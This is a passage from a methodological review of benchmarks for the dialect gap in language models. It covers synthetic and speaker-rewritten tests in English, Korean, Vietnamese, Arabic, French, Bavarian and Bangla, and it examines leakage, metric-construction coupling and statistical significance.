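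The largest losses are hard to attribute to dialect. In the Winograd test, a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, it scored about 88% in standard English but 51 to 54% in all five dialects, which is about what guessing would give. Its score was as low in Chicano English as in the other dialects, although Chicano English is so close to the standard that Multi-VALUE changed barely a fifth of the questions. On a maths test with the same dialects, the model still scored 90% or more.

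As with WinoGrande, the rewriting may have removed or blurred the clues. The speakers' ratings would probably not have revealed this, because the sample of 120 items included only about ten from each of the 12 tests.

Some scores are higher in dialect than in standard English. On MBPP, another programming test, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 74% in standard English with step-by-step reasoning, and 83% or more in every dialect. Rewriting instructions in a dialect is unlikely to raise a programming score by nine points, so the two tests probably differed in something other than dialect.

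### Adding words and spelling

*DialectLLM* (2026) describes a system that changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. It covers American English and eight other national varieties, from Australian to Philippine. The paper compares Australian versions of the same passage produced by different systems. Multi-VALUE changes "roadside restaurants are often your best bet for authentic, home-cooked meals" to "roadside restaurants are often your most good bet authentic, home-cooked meals". Trans-EnV begins the passage with "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" DialectLLM changes less of the grammar and replaces "full parking lots" with "chockers car parks".

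The developers asked linguists and native speakers to rate the features in the eWAVE atlas again on its four-point scale. On average, their ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of the features, and for Indian English the figure was 18%. They found some of the features old-fashioned, such as "thou" in Irish English.

This also affects Multi-VALUE, which uses eWAVE's ratings to decide how often to apply each feature. If a feature rated "pervasive" should have been rated "common", the program applies it every time instead of 60% of the time. The new ratings are also open to doubt, because some varieties were rated by a single linguist and the ratings describe a whole country, while eWAVE often describes a region or a social group.

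DialectLLM's developers then compared it with Trans-EnV. Three native speakers for each of six varieties read 120 pairs of conversations in random order and preferred DialectLLM's version in about 99% of comparisons. A preference this large is strong evidence that Trans-EnV's text sounds unnatural to speakers, at least in conversations of this kind.

The comparison may have especially disadvantaged Trans-EnV. Lee and colleagues designed it for short test questions, with about two changes each, while the conversations had many more places to apply a dialect feature. Three of the six varieties, Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English, are also not among the 18 dialects in their study. The speakers chose the better of two versions, and were told to pick the "less bad" one if both were poor, so the result doesn't show that DialectLLM's text is hard to tell from a real speaker's.

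DialectLLM's benchmark tests whether models can identify a variety and choose a suitable reply in it, rather than measuring a dialect gap on ordinary tasks. The best of 17 models, most of them from 2025, reached about 70%, and none averaged as much as 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time.

The developers also trained models on their synthetic conversations. The models' accuracy at identifying the variety used in single-turn conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%. The same system had generated both the training and test conversations, though it built them around different key words. On real texts from the International Corpus of English, the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 38.9% to 58.3%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the much smaller gain on real text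 suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise patterns specific to the system's output.

### When the scorer and the training data share a word list

In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) examined how much synthetic Korean dialect data can replace real data. Recordings from five Korean dialect regions exist, but their licence forbids researchers from sharing the text. If synthetic sentences worked as well, others could repeat the research without the recordings.

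Han built KoDialectBench, a benchmark with three tasks and 200 items from each region. A model has to put a dialect sentence into standard Korean, identify the region a sentence comes from, or rewrite a standard sentence in a given dialect. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model, on either real or synthetic examples. Han made the synthetic examples using rules that replaced standard Korean forms with dialect forms collected from the training part of the recordings.

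The main measure is recovery, the share of the gain from real data that synthetic data also gives:

recovery = (score after synthetic training − score before training) / (score after real training − score before training)

Before training, the model named the right region for 24.7% of the sentences. Training on real data raised this to 79.4%, and training on 26,600 synthetic examples raised it to 74.6%. The synthetic data therefore produced 91.2% of the gain from real data (49.9 of 54.7 percentage points). For translation into standard Korean, it produced 63.7% of the gain.

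For writing in dialect, the recovery depended on the scoring method. It was 72.4% when the score measured the overlap in letter sequences between the model's sentence and what a speaker had really said. When the score counted known dialect words and endings, or markers, in the output, the recovery was 92.3% for the amount of dialect and 119.3% for using markers of the right region. The last figure is above 100% because training on imitation dialect raised that score more than training on real dialect did.

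Han found the reason by listing every form the rules could produce. For all five regions, the list contained every marker the scorer counted, including all 12,790 for the island of Jeju. The rules had filled the training data with the same words that the scorer later counted.

To measure the effect, Han split the markers before generating new training data. The rules could use 80% of them, and the scorer counted only the other 20%. Han compared the resulting model with one trained on data made with the full list, using 8,600 synthetic examples and the same scorer for each. The figures are recovery rates.

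| Measure | Rules could use all markers | Scored markers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect, by markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Right region, by markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect, compared with a speaker's sentence | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Withholding a fifth of the markers made the marker scores collapse, while the three measures that don't use the list rose slightly. The rises are probably due to chance, since repeating a training run with a different random start changed the same measures by 2 to 6 points. With a second set of synthetic sentences, the marker scores fell almost identically, to 8.4%.

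Neither 91.8% nor 8.1% is a good estimate of how well the model writes dialect. The first counts words from a list that the rules covered completely, and the second counts only words that the rules left out. The low figure does show that the model had learned hardly any dialect words beyond those in its rules. But if its dialect ability had fallen by more than 80 points, its sentences should also have become less like a speaker's, and they did not.

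Han also varied the overlap while leaving the models and their output unchanged. For this, Han defined coverage as

coverage = markers that the scorer counts and the rules can produce / all markers that the scorer counts

and drew 200 different scoring lists at each of five levels, all of the same length. The results are for the model trained on 26,600 synthetic examples.

| Coverage | Median recovery |
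|---|---|
| 0% | −54.8% |
| 25% | −0.9% |
| 50% | 32.8% |
| 75% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 84.8% |

Most word lists with no overlap gave a recovery between −191% and 10%, while at full coverage the range was only 74% to 97%. A negative value means that the model used fewer of the listed markers than it had before training. The same sentences can therefore look like a failure or a near-complete success, depending on the word list. The result for lists with no overlap is very uncertain, because those lists distinguished less clearly between the untrained model and the one trained on real data.

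The main comparison has some weaknesses. Each model comes from a single training run, and the two training sets shared only 66.2% of their source sentences. About 3% of the training examples contained endings that were meant to be withheld, though this should have raised the low score. No speakers judged the output, and comparing it with a single reference sentence penalises other correct wordings. These weaknesses seem too small to explain a fall of more than 80 points on one measure and none on the others.

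### Why this is not contamination

In Han's study, the training data and the scorer shared a list of dialect forms, but no test sentence had leaked into the training data. Searching the training data for test sentences would therefore have found nothing wrong. Writing new test sentences after training prevents contamination, but it wouldn't have solved this problem as long as the scorer used the same list. Han checks for the problem by removing every form that the rules can produce from the scorer's list and seeing whether anything is left.

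English studies can have a similar problem even though they score answers rather than dialect words. Ziems and colleagues trained models on Indian English generated by rules and tested them on questions made with the same rules. BERT gained 4.3 points and RoBERTa 4.2. On questions that speakers had corrected, both gained 2.8 points, about a third less. Most features in the corrected questions still come from the rules, so the gain could be even smaller on questions that speakers wrote from scratch.

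Training on synthetic text raised BERT's score on Multi-VALUE's version of Singapore English from 61.5 to 74.7. There is no corrected test for this dialect, so it is unknown whether the model also improved on the English that people write in Singapore.

### What synthetic tests are good for

A rule-based system can change one feature of a text and keep everything else the same, which is almost never possible with real dialect text. Researchers can take questions that a model answers correctly, apply a single rule and count how many answers become wrong. The method only requires that the construction exists in the dialect and that the rule applies it correctly, and a few speakers can check both. The program doesn't have to imitate a whole dialect or use data on how often speakers use the feature.

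Ziems and colleagues examined questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English but wrongly after rewriting. Double negatives sometimes changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no". More surprisingly, leaving out words such as "did" or "is" could make the model answer a yes-or-no question with a noun phrase. Speakers of Indian English had accepted questions of this kind, such as "You get the point?", 99.9% of the time. A developer can fix such a fault without knowing how large the overall dialect gap is.

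Synthetic text also makes it easier to search for weaknesses. A program can rewrite thousands of items in many dialects, and speakers then need to check only the ones where the model's answer changed. They would discard items with broken grammar or a different meaning and keep the real failures. The resulting list is useful, but the share of failures among the checked items is a poor guide to how often a speaker would run into them.

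Synthetic dialects used for training avoid the problem of shared rules if the test consists of natural text. *DialUp!* (2025) fine-tunes translation models on artificial dialects generated with Bafna and colleagues' method. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* also used altered text only for training, and tested models on existing dialect datasets. The researchers first checked that their changes broke words into pieces roughly as real dialect spelling does, which was the only respect in which the altered text had to resemble dialect.

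## Tests in which speakers rewrite the same items

People who speak a dialect can rewrite test items instead of a program. They rephrase each item from the standard dialect the way they would say it, keeping the same correct answer. A model then answers both versions. If it gets the standard version right and the dialect version wrong, the topic and the underlying problem can't explain the difference, since they are the same in both.

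These tests work only if speakers change nothing but the dialect and there are enough items to distinguish changes in the model's answers from chance.

### Six dialects of Vietnamese

VialectBench, the Vietnamese test by Tran and colleagues, starts from 400 items in standard Vietnamese. People from six regions rewrote every item, producing 2,400 dialect versions. The items cover four tasks: naming the emotion in a social-media post, deciding how one sentence relates to another, finding an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions about school texts.

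The table gives losses in points compared with standard Vietnamese, so a negative number is a gain. Every column except the last is an average over ten models. The last column shows only GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the strongest of the ten. The other nine are open models with at most 9 billion weights.

| Dialect group | Multiple choice | Inference | Answers in a passage | Emotion | All tasks | GPT-4o, all tasks |
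|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thanh Hoa | 3.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 3.3 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 2.1 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Southern | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Scores fell by 2.82 points on average, but the change ranged from a gain of 0.42 in the Northern group to a loss of 6.17 between Quang Binh and Hue. Standard Vietnamese is close to the Northern variety, which probably explains why the Northern versions caused no loss. GPT-4o scored 77.8 on standard Vietnamese and between 75.8 and 77.7 on the dialects. On multiple-choice questions, it got 94% right in standard Vietnamese and at least 93% in every dialect.

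The largest loss, an average of 9.8 points across ten models, was on passage questions from Quang Binh to Hue. Much of it came from two weak models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral 7B, which each lost 20 points or more after rounding. The other eight lost 7.0 points on average.

Tran and colleagues also measured each version's perplexity under a small language model. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the words of a text. The versions from Quang Binh to Hue had on average 3.3 times the perplexity of their originals, and the Northern ones 0.93 times. Ranking the six groups by perplexity gives almost the same order as ranking them by loss. Length can't explain the losses, since the dialect versions were only about 1% shorter than the originals.

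### How good the rewrites are

Two reviewers checked each version. They rated 58.4% of the versions fully authentic as dialect, 36.6% partly authentic and 5.0% not authentic. For meaning, 72.1% passed fully, 21.4% partly and 6.5% not at all.

The last figure matters because the average loss is small. If 6.5% of the versions no longer had the original meaning, and the models' scores on them halved from about 62 to 31, that alone would lower the overall score by 2.0 points, most of the 2.82 that Tran and colleagues found. If rewriting itself damaged the items, scores on the Northern versions should have dropped too, but this is only a partial check because Northern speakers probably had less to change. A better check would be to rescore the models on only the versions that both reviewers fully accepted. Tran and colleagues don't report that score, or ratings for each region.

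The choice of items probably makes the loss larger than it would be on ordinary text. Tran and colleagues used a dialect dictionary to find sentences with many words that vary between regions, and they acknowledge that the test may contain too many such words.

The passages may have the opposite effect. For passage questions, the speakers rewrote the question but left the passage in standard Vietnamese, and for inference they rewrote only one of the two sentences. The passage questions are realistic in that people do ask questions in dialect about standard Wikipedia articles, but they don't measure how well a model reads a long text in dialect. A dialect question may also be harder to match to a standard passage than to one in the same dialect, so the net effect is unclear.

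### How small a loss a test can detect

Tran and colleagues don't state how many items each of the four tasks has, but all the accuracies they report are whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 items per task.

Suppose a model answers 100 items in both versions. Six answers turn from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so its score falls by four points. If dialect made no difference, each of the eight changed answers would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a tossed coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to two is

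*p* = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 74 / 256 ≈ 0.29

The three numbers in brackets count the ways none, one or two of the eight could go the less common way, and the factor of 2 covers splits in either direction. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. Chance alone would produce a four-point loss of this kind more than a quarter of the time, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

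Using the same items twice still makes the comparison much more precise. If scores of 64 and 60 came from two separate sets of 100 items, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 13 points. If they came from the same 100 items, and eight answers changed between right and wrong, it would be about 5.5 points.

On this test, even a five-point loss on one task in one dialect can't be significant. The strongest case is five answers turning wrong and none turning right, which gives a *p* of 2/32, or 0.06. GPT-4o never lost more than five points on any of the three tasks that score answers as right or wrong, so none of its losses on them in a single dialect can be distinguished from chance.

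The average for a region is more reliable. All ten models scored lower on the versions from Quang Binh to Hue, which is very unlikely to be chance. These versions are therefore harder for the models, but the dialect may not be the reason. All ten were tested on the same rewrites, so a faulty one could have lowered every model's score.

More items would make the results for single models clearer. If answers changed in the same proportions as in the example, *p* would be about 0.08 with 200 items and 0.02 with 300.

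### Reasoning problems in African American English

ReDial has 1,216 pairs, each made up of an original problem and its rewrite. To create them, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, had 13 speakers of African American English rewrite problems from seven tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Speakers with a background in computing rewrote the programming problems. The speakers edited each other's versions to make them sound natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that all numbers and conditions were still there. Faulty versions went back to the speakers until every one passed.

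The researchers tested 13 models in late 2024, all since overtaken by newer ones. With a plain prompt, the average share of problems solved fell from 59.7% on the originals to 52.9% on the rewrites. The drop was significant for every model except the smallest Llama, using McNemar's test corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI's o1 fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%, a net loss of about 32 problems, but with 1,216 pairs even that drop was significant.

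Even a significant gap can depend on the wording of the prompt. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 83.2% to 71.6%. About 80% of that drop came from the 240 planning problems, in which a model works out how long a set of overlapping steps will take. GPT-4o's score on these fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. With an instruction to think step by step, its planning score fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%, and its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. But the same instruction widened the older GPT-4's overall gap from 6.7 points to 11.5.

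Using ReDial, Lin and colleagues found that automatic rewriting understated the dialect gap for African American English. Scores fell less when they inserted typical features of the dialect into standard problems than when speakers rewrote the problems. Ziems and colleagues had expected models to do at least as well on real dialect as on text converted by rules. Lin and colleagues think the speakers also followed conversational habits that lists of grammatical features don't include.

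### The same questions in five Arabic dialects

The largest of these tests, *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), is in Arabic. Speakers translated 3,135 multiple-choice questions on 32 school and professional subjects from English into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. A Modern Standard Arabic version serves as the reference. The main results are averages over 19 open models with at most 13 billion weights. Guessing would score 25%.

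| Version | Average accuracy | Loss from Modern Standard Arabic | Words shared with Modern Standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | −10.9 | – |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 51.9% | – | – |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 3.0 | 0.59 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 3.7 | 0.70 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 5.3 | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 6.9 | 0.41 |

The last column is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions, divided by the number that appear in either. Moroccan shares the fewest words with the standard and has the largest loss, but Saudi shares the most and has only the third-smallest loss.

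Scores on the five dialects average 47.7%, which is 4.2 points, or 8.1%, below the score on the standard version. Corrected for guessing, the loss is 15.6%. With so many questions, chance is not a plausible explanation for the loss. Even if a fifth of a model's answers changed between two versions, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points.

Altakrori and colleagues told the translators to avoid exaggerated dialect and to use standard terms where speakers would, which probably kept the gap small. These instructions are realistic for questions about law or chemistry, but the Vietnamese approach did the opposite and favoured items full of regional words. The two average losses are therefore not a fair comparison of the languages.

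Larger models scored higher, but the gap between their standard and dialect scores was not necessarily smaller. Jais-2, an Arabic model that came out after the main experiments, has versions with 8 billion and 72 billion weights. The larger version scored 12 points higher in both standard Arabic and the dialects, so the gap barely changed (3.7 and 3.5 points).

Altakrori and colleagues also tried telling the models which dialect a question was in. This lowered accuracy by about two points on average, roughly half the dialect gap. Machine-translating the dialect questions into English raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but mostly because of two models that were poor at Arabic in general. Translating them into Modern Standard Arabic, by way of English, made no significant difference.

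AraDiCE, an earlier collection of 45,000 examples in Egyptian, Syrian and Gulf Arabic, was cheaper to make. According to Altakrori and colleagues, it consists mostly of existing tests that were translated by machine and then corrected by people. Like the corrected questions in Indian English, such text can be free of errors and still differ from what speakers would write.

The next table puts the three tests with comparable scores side by side. ReDial's figures are for the plain prompt.

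| Test | Items per version | Models | Standard | Dialect | Loss in points | Loss as share of standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VialectBench | 400 | 10 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 2.8 | 4.5% |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | 3,135 | 19 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 4.2 | 8.1% |
| ReDial | 1,216 | 13 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 | 11.4% |

### Parallel sentences without a gap to measure

Parallel text doesn't always make it possible to measure a dialect gap. For *INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026), speakers translated 1,000 Hindi sentences into Odia and 11 dialects from three Indian states. The collection has 13,000 sentence pairs. Its tasks are identifying a sentence's dialect, choosing the right translation from four options, and translating. None of these tasks has a version in the standard language, so the results can't show how much worse a model does on dialect.

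GPT-4o scored an F1 of 4.25 at naming the dialect and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.62, while a small model pretrained on Indian languages scored 89.75 after fine-tuning. The comparison is unfair to the two large models because their prompt asked them to name the dialect without listing the 11 options. Some of the expected answers are names of towns, such as Meerut, so a model that gave that dialect a broader name would have been marked wrong.

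Some sentences can't be identified by dialect. Sharma and colleagues give the example "My teacher explained how cosmic rays are formed", whose Meerut version is word for word the same as the Hindi.

Parallel data also creates a risk of contamination within the dataset. Sharma and colleagues used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, but they don't say whether they kept all versions of a sentence in the same split. If they didn't, a model tested on translating a Kulluvi sentence into Hindi may have already been trained on the correct Hindi sentence as the translation of a Mandyali one. This could have inflated their best score for translating into the standard, a BLEU of 61.3.

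### Quebec idioms, where the items differ

In Quebec, *Attache ta tuque avec de la broche* (literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire") is advice to brace yourself. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France. Models chose the meaning of each expression from ten definitions, so guessing would score about 10%.

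Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 did better on those from Quebec, and 28 showed no significant difference. Here are some of the scores, in per cent.

| Model | France | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 84.7 | 57.4 |
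| Chocolatine-2-14B | 72.1 | 11.3 |

With nearly 5,000 items on each side, a difference of 3.4 points is always significant, even at the strict threshold of 0.001 that Beauchemin and colleagues used. But the two lists contain different expressions, and one list may be harder. The Quebec list comes mainly from a dictionary of Quebec expressions, which can include rare and old ones. The other list comes mainly from a book of the 1,001 favourite expressions of the French, which are presumably well known.

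Testing people on the same lists could show whether the models' gap is due to dialect. It would be if Quebecers recognised 98% of the Quebec list and French people 98% of the French one. If Quebecers recognised only 90% of their list, GPT-5.1 would match them. Beauchemin and colleagues have not yet collected these figures but plan to.

Some of the scores may not reflect knowledge of idioms. Chocolatine, a model fine-tuned for French, scored barely above chance on the Quebec list, whereas other models with similar scores on the French list got close to half of the Quebec expressions right. Gemini 3 Pro scored ten points lower on the Quebec list than its predecessor. A technical fault, such as answers in the wrong format, could explain both results. Some of the sources are on public websites, so models may also have memorised definitions.

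GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, are the newest models in any of these tests. The parallel tests mostly used small open models or large ones from 2024, so they measured gaps in systems older or weaker than the best of late 2026. Yang found that GPT-5.5 still did worse in African American English, which suggests that gaps had not disappeared in stronger models.

Idioms also show a limit of rewriting. A parallel test starts from items written in the standard variety and can include only what people can express in both varieties, so dialect expressions with no standard counterpart rarely come up. The Quebec test covers such expressions but can't strictly compare the two varieties.

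### Translated and natural questions

When speakers translate a test, they keep its topics. *Slot and Intent Detection Resources for Bavarian and Lithuanian* (Winkler, Juozapaityte and colleagues, 2024) compares translated commands to a digital assistant with ones that speakers made up. One translated Bavarian command is a request for the weather in New York City, while a speaker making up their own asked for the weather in *äding*, the town of Altötting. A model that handles the first may fail on the second because it doesn't recognise the place.

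Winkler and colleagues concluded that translated data can give overly optimistic scores, although models made much the same kinds of errors on translated and natural data. But scores aren't always higher on translated data. Krückl and colleagues' models did worse on natural Bavarian queries than on one set of translations but better than on another.

The Arabic test covers topics, including American history and professional law, that many speakers would write about in standard Arabic. A dialect version of such an item can be correct even though hardly anyone would write it. Rewritten sentences are also tidier than everyday messages. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their translations may miss spontaneous dialect, in which speakers often switch between languages.

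### Reading dialect and writing it

Almost all of these tests measure whether a model understands dialect. The answer is a letter, a number or a few words, so a model can score perfectly without being able to write a sentence in the dialect. Painter and colleagues give the example of a customer in northern England who writes, "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." A current model understands this but replies in standard American English. Painter and colleagues argue that people should be able to choose a reply in dialect, though not every customer wants one.

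Their experiments with DiaLLM, a set of adapted open models, show that the two abilities can develop separately. They first continued the models' pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned them on answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into one dialect, and finally used three methods to train them to prefer dialectal answers. This last stage visibly changed how the models wrote but hardly changed their benchmark scores. Qwen3-8B, adapted to Indian English, scored 89.8 on sentiment recognition before this stage and between 89.6 and 90.0 after it.

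Two speakers each of Indian, Northern British and Australian English compared answers to 25 casual prompts from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary one and one fine-tuned on dialect. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance.

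One of the three methods produced the most features from the eWAVE atlas, as counted by the classifier used to reward the model in training. But in all three varieties, the judges chose its answers least often as the most dialectal. As in Han's Korean study, counting features from the list used in training was a poor measure of dialect quality. The exact percentages are uncertain because each variety had only two judges, who agreed only modestly.

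Other studies also find that models read dialect better than they write it:

- In *Proceedings of the 13th Workshop on NLP for Similar Languages* (2026), Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi report that seven models chose the right slang term in Indian or Australian English 49% of the time, but supplied it themselves only 3% of the time. The second task is harder for people too, since several words may fit the gap.
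- Another study in the same volume found that models translated adequately out of Piedmontese, a Romance language of northwestern Italy, but had trouble translating into it.
- *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) includes a 7-billion-weight Arabic model by Cohere. When it translated from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect, an automatic judge gave it 3.9 out of 5 for meaning but only 2.4 for using the right dialect.

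Dialect that convinces outsiders may not convince speakers. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 speakers rated AI-generated Bavarian answers and a human-translated answer. They recognised the human translation as good dialect. The faults in the generated answers included a northern German word, *sabbeln* ("to blabber"), and the Bavarian pronoun *ma* ("we") where the grammar doesn't allow it. Another answer was in Standard German except for one dialect word.

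### Why tagging and names are missing

VialectBench, DialectalArabicMMLU, ReDial and INDIC-DIALECT include neither part-of-speech tagging nor named-entity recognition, probably because having speakers rewrite existing items saves much less work for these tasks. A multiple-choice question keeps the same answer when a speaker rewords it, but tags belong to individual words. If a Bavarian speaker rewrites a Standard German sentence with a doubled article or a "do" verb, someone has to tag the new words, which have no counterpart in the original.

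A parallel tagging test would therefore need annotators to tag every version and match the corresponding words. Researchers could then count how often a tagger gets a word right in Standard German (*brauchst*) but its counterpart wrong in Bavarian (*brausch*), and report words with no counterpart separately.

Names would be easier, because a rewrite usually mentions the same people and places. *München* may become *Minga*, but it is still labelled as a place, and only its position in the sentence needs marking again. The closest existing dataset is xSID, a set of commands in which details such as times and places are marked. But its sentences are short and its names come from the English originals, so it contains few names like *äding* or *Wastl*.

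## What results on some dialects say about others

Tests with rewritten items can show how a model copes with six dialects of Vietnamese or five of Arabic. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that, namely that the model generalises across dialects, including ones that nobody has tested. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The tested dialects represent the untested ones.
2. The tested dialects were missing from the model's training.
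3. Only the dialect differs between the standard test and the dialect test.
4. The score measures the ability that the conclusion is about.

Researchers can work on the last three premises one dialect at a time, for example with newly written sentences, parallel items and scoring that speakers have checked. These methods don't help with the first premise, because a better test of one dialect doesn't measure how similar other dialects are to it.

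### Which dialects get tested

Researchers rarely choose dialects at random. In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen acknowledge that they chose dialects largely based on the available data. Of the 30 dialects they tested in translation, 16 were Arabic, and the other six languages had two or three each. *DialUp!* took most of its 49 varieties from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, and used only one script per language family, which excluded Turkic languages written in Cyrillic. Yang had to use public English datasets built in different ways, and calls for parallel datasets that dialect communities have validated.

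Dialects that have test data are often easier for models, for some of the same reasons that they have test data. If a dialect has a Wikipedia, annotators may freely use its text, but developers also pretrain models on it, as happened with Bavarian. If a dialect is close to a standard, researchers can adapt existing guidelines and tests, and a model will also recognise more of the words. A research group that works on a dialect may publish raw text as well as a test. Models therefore probably do worse on untested dialects than on tested ones. Some tests are exceptions, such as the Vietnamese one, whose makers looked for sentences full of regional words.

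Data for a single dialect can also represent only some of its speakers. Arabic has more than 26 dialects and hundreds of sub-dialects, according to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026). Egyptian is the most thoroughly modelled of them, but in NLP "Egyptian Arabic" has tacitly come to mean the speech of educated people in Cairo. The paper links this to prestige, since speakers of prestigious dialects have the means to take part online and so contribute more text. A good score on "Egyptian Arabic" may therefore not hold for other Egyptians.

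Even text with the right label may contain little dialect. *DialUp!* used an automatic measure to score how dialectal Arabic texts are. The dialect sentences in FLORES-200 averaged only 28%, while sentences in the same dialects from MADAR, another collection, averaged 59%.

### Leaving one dialect out

Researchers can test the first premise by training a model on all their dialects except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each dialect. In *Cross-Dialect NER for Bangla Regional Dialects*, Refat, Sarker and colleagues (2026) did this for named-entity recognition in five dialects of Bangladesh, fine-tuning eight BERT-type models on four dialects at a time. Multilingual-E5 Large, a model derived from XLM-R, had the highest F1 on all five.

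| Dialect left out | Accuracy, E5 Large | F1, E5 Large | F1, weakest of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | 99.39% | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Barishal | 98.40% | 92.3 | 82.4 |
| Sylhet | 98.11% | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Noakhali | 98.24% | 90.0 | 81.2 |
| Chittagong | 96.49% | 82.4 | 72.7 |

Accuracy is almost the same for all five dialects, but F1 differs by 15 points between Mymensingh and Chittagong. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 90,755 of the 101,817 words in the dataset are not names, so a program that found no names would be 89.1% accurate, with an F1 of zero. Refat and colleagues suggest that the Mymensingh dialect is closer to Standard Bangla, and that the Chittagong dialect has more words and sounds of its own.

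Most of the "names" in the dataset are ordinary words. *ANCHOLIK-NER* (Paul, Preotee and colleagues, 2026) describes nine types of label, including family relations such as "uncle", foods, colours and everyday objects. Only about a quarter of the 11,062 labelled words are names of people, places or organisations, and just 194 are names of people. The F1 scores therefore mostly measure whether a model recognises ordinary vocabulary in an unfamiliar dialect, and are weaker evidence of whether it would recognise an unfamiliar local form of a person's name.

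### The same sentences in training and test

The dialects in this dataset also share their source sentences. Most of the text comes from a translation dataset by Faria, Moin and colleagues (2023), *Vashantor*, in which two or three people per region, aged 23 to 27, translated the same 2,500 Standard Bangla sentences into their dialect. One of these means "I saw you after a long time":

| Variety | Sentence, in Latin letters |
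|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | onek din por tomake dekhlam |
| Chittagong | boutdin for tõyare deilam |
| Noakhali | mela din hor tomar deya hailam |

Another 2,940 sentences come from a collection that covers only three of the dialects. Paul and colleagues had the standard versions of these sentences translated into the other two, so almost every sentence should exist in all five dialects. The label counts are consistent with this, since each dialect has between 2,202 and 2,223 labelled words, with 38 or 39 of them marked as people.

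When a model is tested on Barishal, its training data therefore probably includes nearly every test sentence in four other dialects, along with the answers. For example, one Barishal test sentence means "Rahim took his red cow to Dhaka". A model could learn from the other four versions that "Dhaka" is a place and "red" is a colour, and would then only have to recognise similar spellings in the Barishal version.

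Refat and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word in a sentence contributes to a prediction. In both examples they show, "uncle's" and "to Dhaka", nearly all the model's confidence came from the labelled word and almost none from the words around it. This is consistent with the model having memorised words, though two examples can't establish how it usually works. The researchers say they have not ruled out leakage and plan to measure how many words the dialects share.

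It is unclear how much the overlap raised the scores. Memorised words help less when a dialect's own form looks very different, which may partly explain why Chittagong scored lowest. A cleaner experiment would leave source sentences out of training as well as a dialect. Researchers could train the model on 80% of the sentences in four dialects and test it on the other 20%, about 700 sentences, in the fifth. They could also test a simple program that gives each word the label it had most often in training. If the program scored nearly as high as the language model, the result would be weak evidence of the language model's ability.

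Larger losses have occurred in Arabic. Refat and colleagues cite Konooz, a 2025 corpus with 16 dialects and ten subject areas. Name recognisers tested on it performed up to 30% worse across dialects and up to 38% worse across subject areas.

Even without leakage, five results would be a weak basis for predicting a sixth. The average F1 of E5 Large is 90.5 and the standard deviation between dialects is 5.36. If the five were a random sample, the 95% range for the next dialect would be

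90.5 ± 2.78 × 5.36 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 90.5 ± 16.3

or anything from 74 up to the maximum. The factor 2.78 allows for having only five results. Faria and colleagues count 55 regional languages in Bangladesh, and they chose their five regions partly because the dialects there differ markedly from the standard. The others might therefore be easier, unlike in the usual case where researchers choose dialects with plenty of data.

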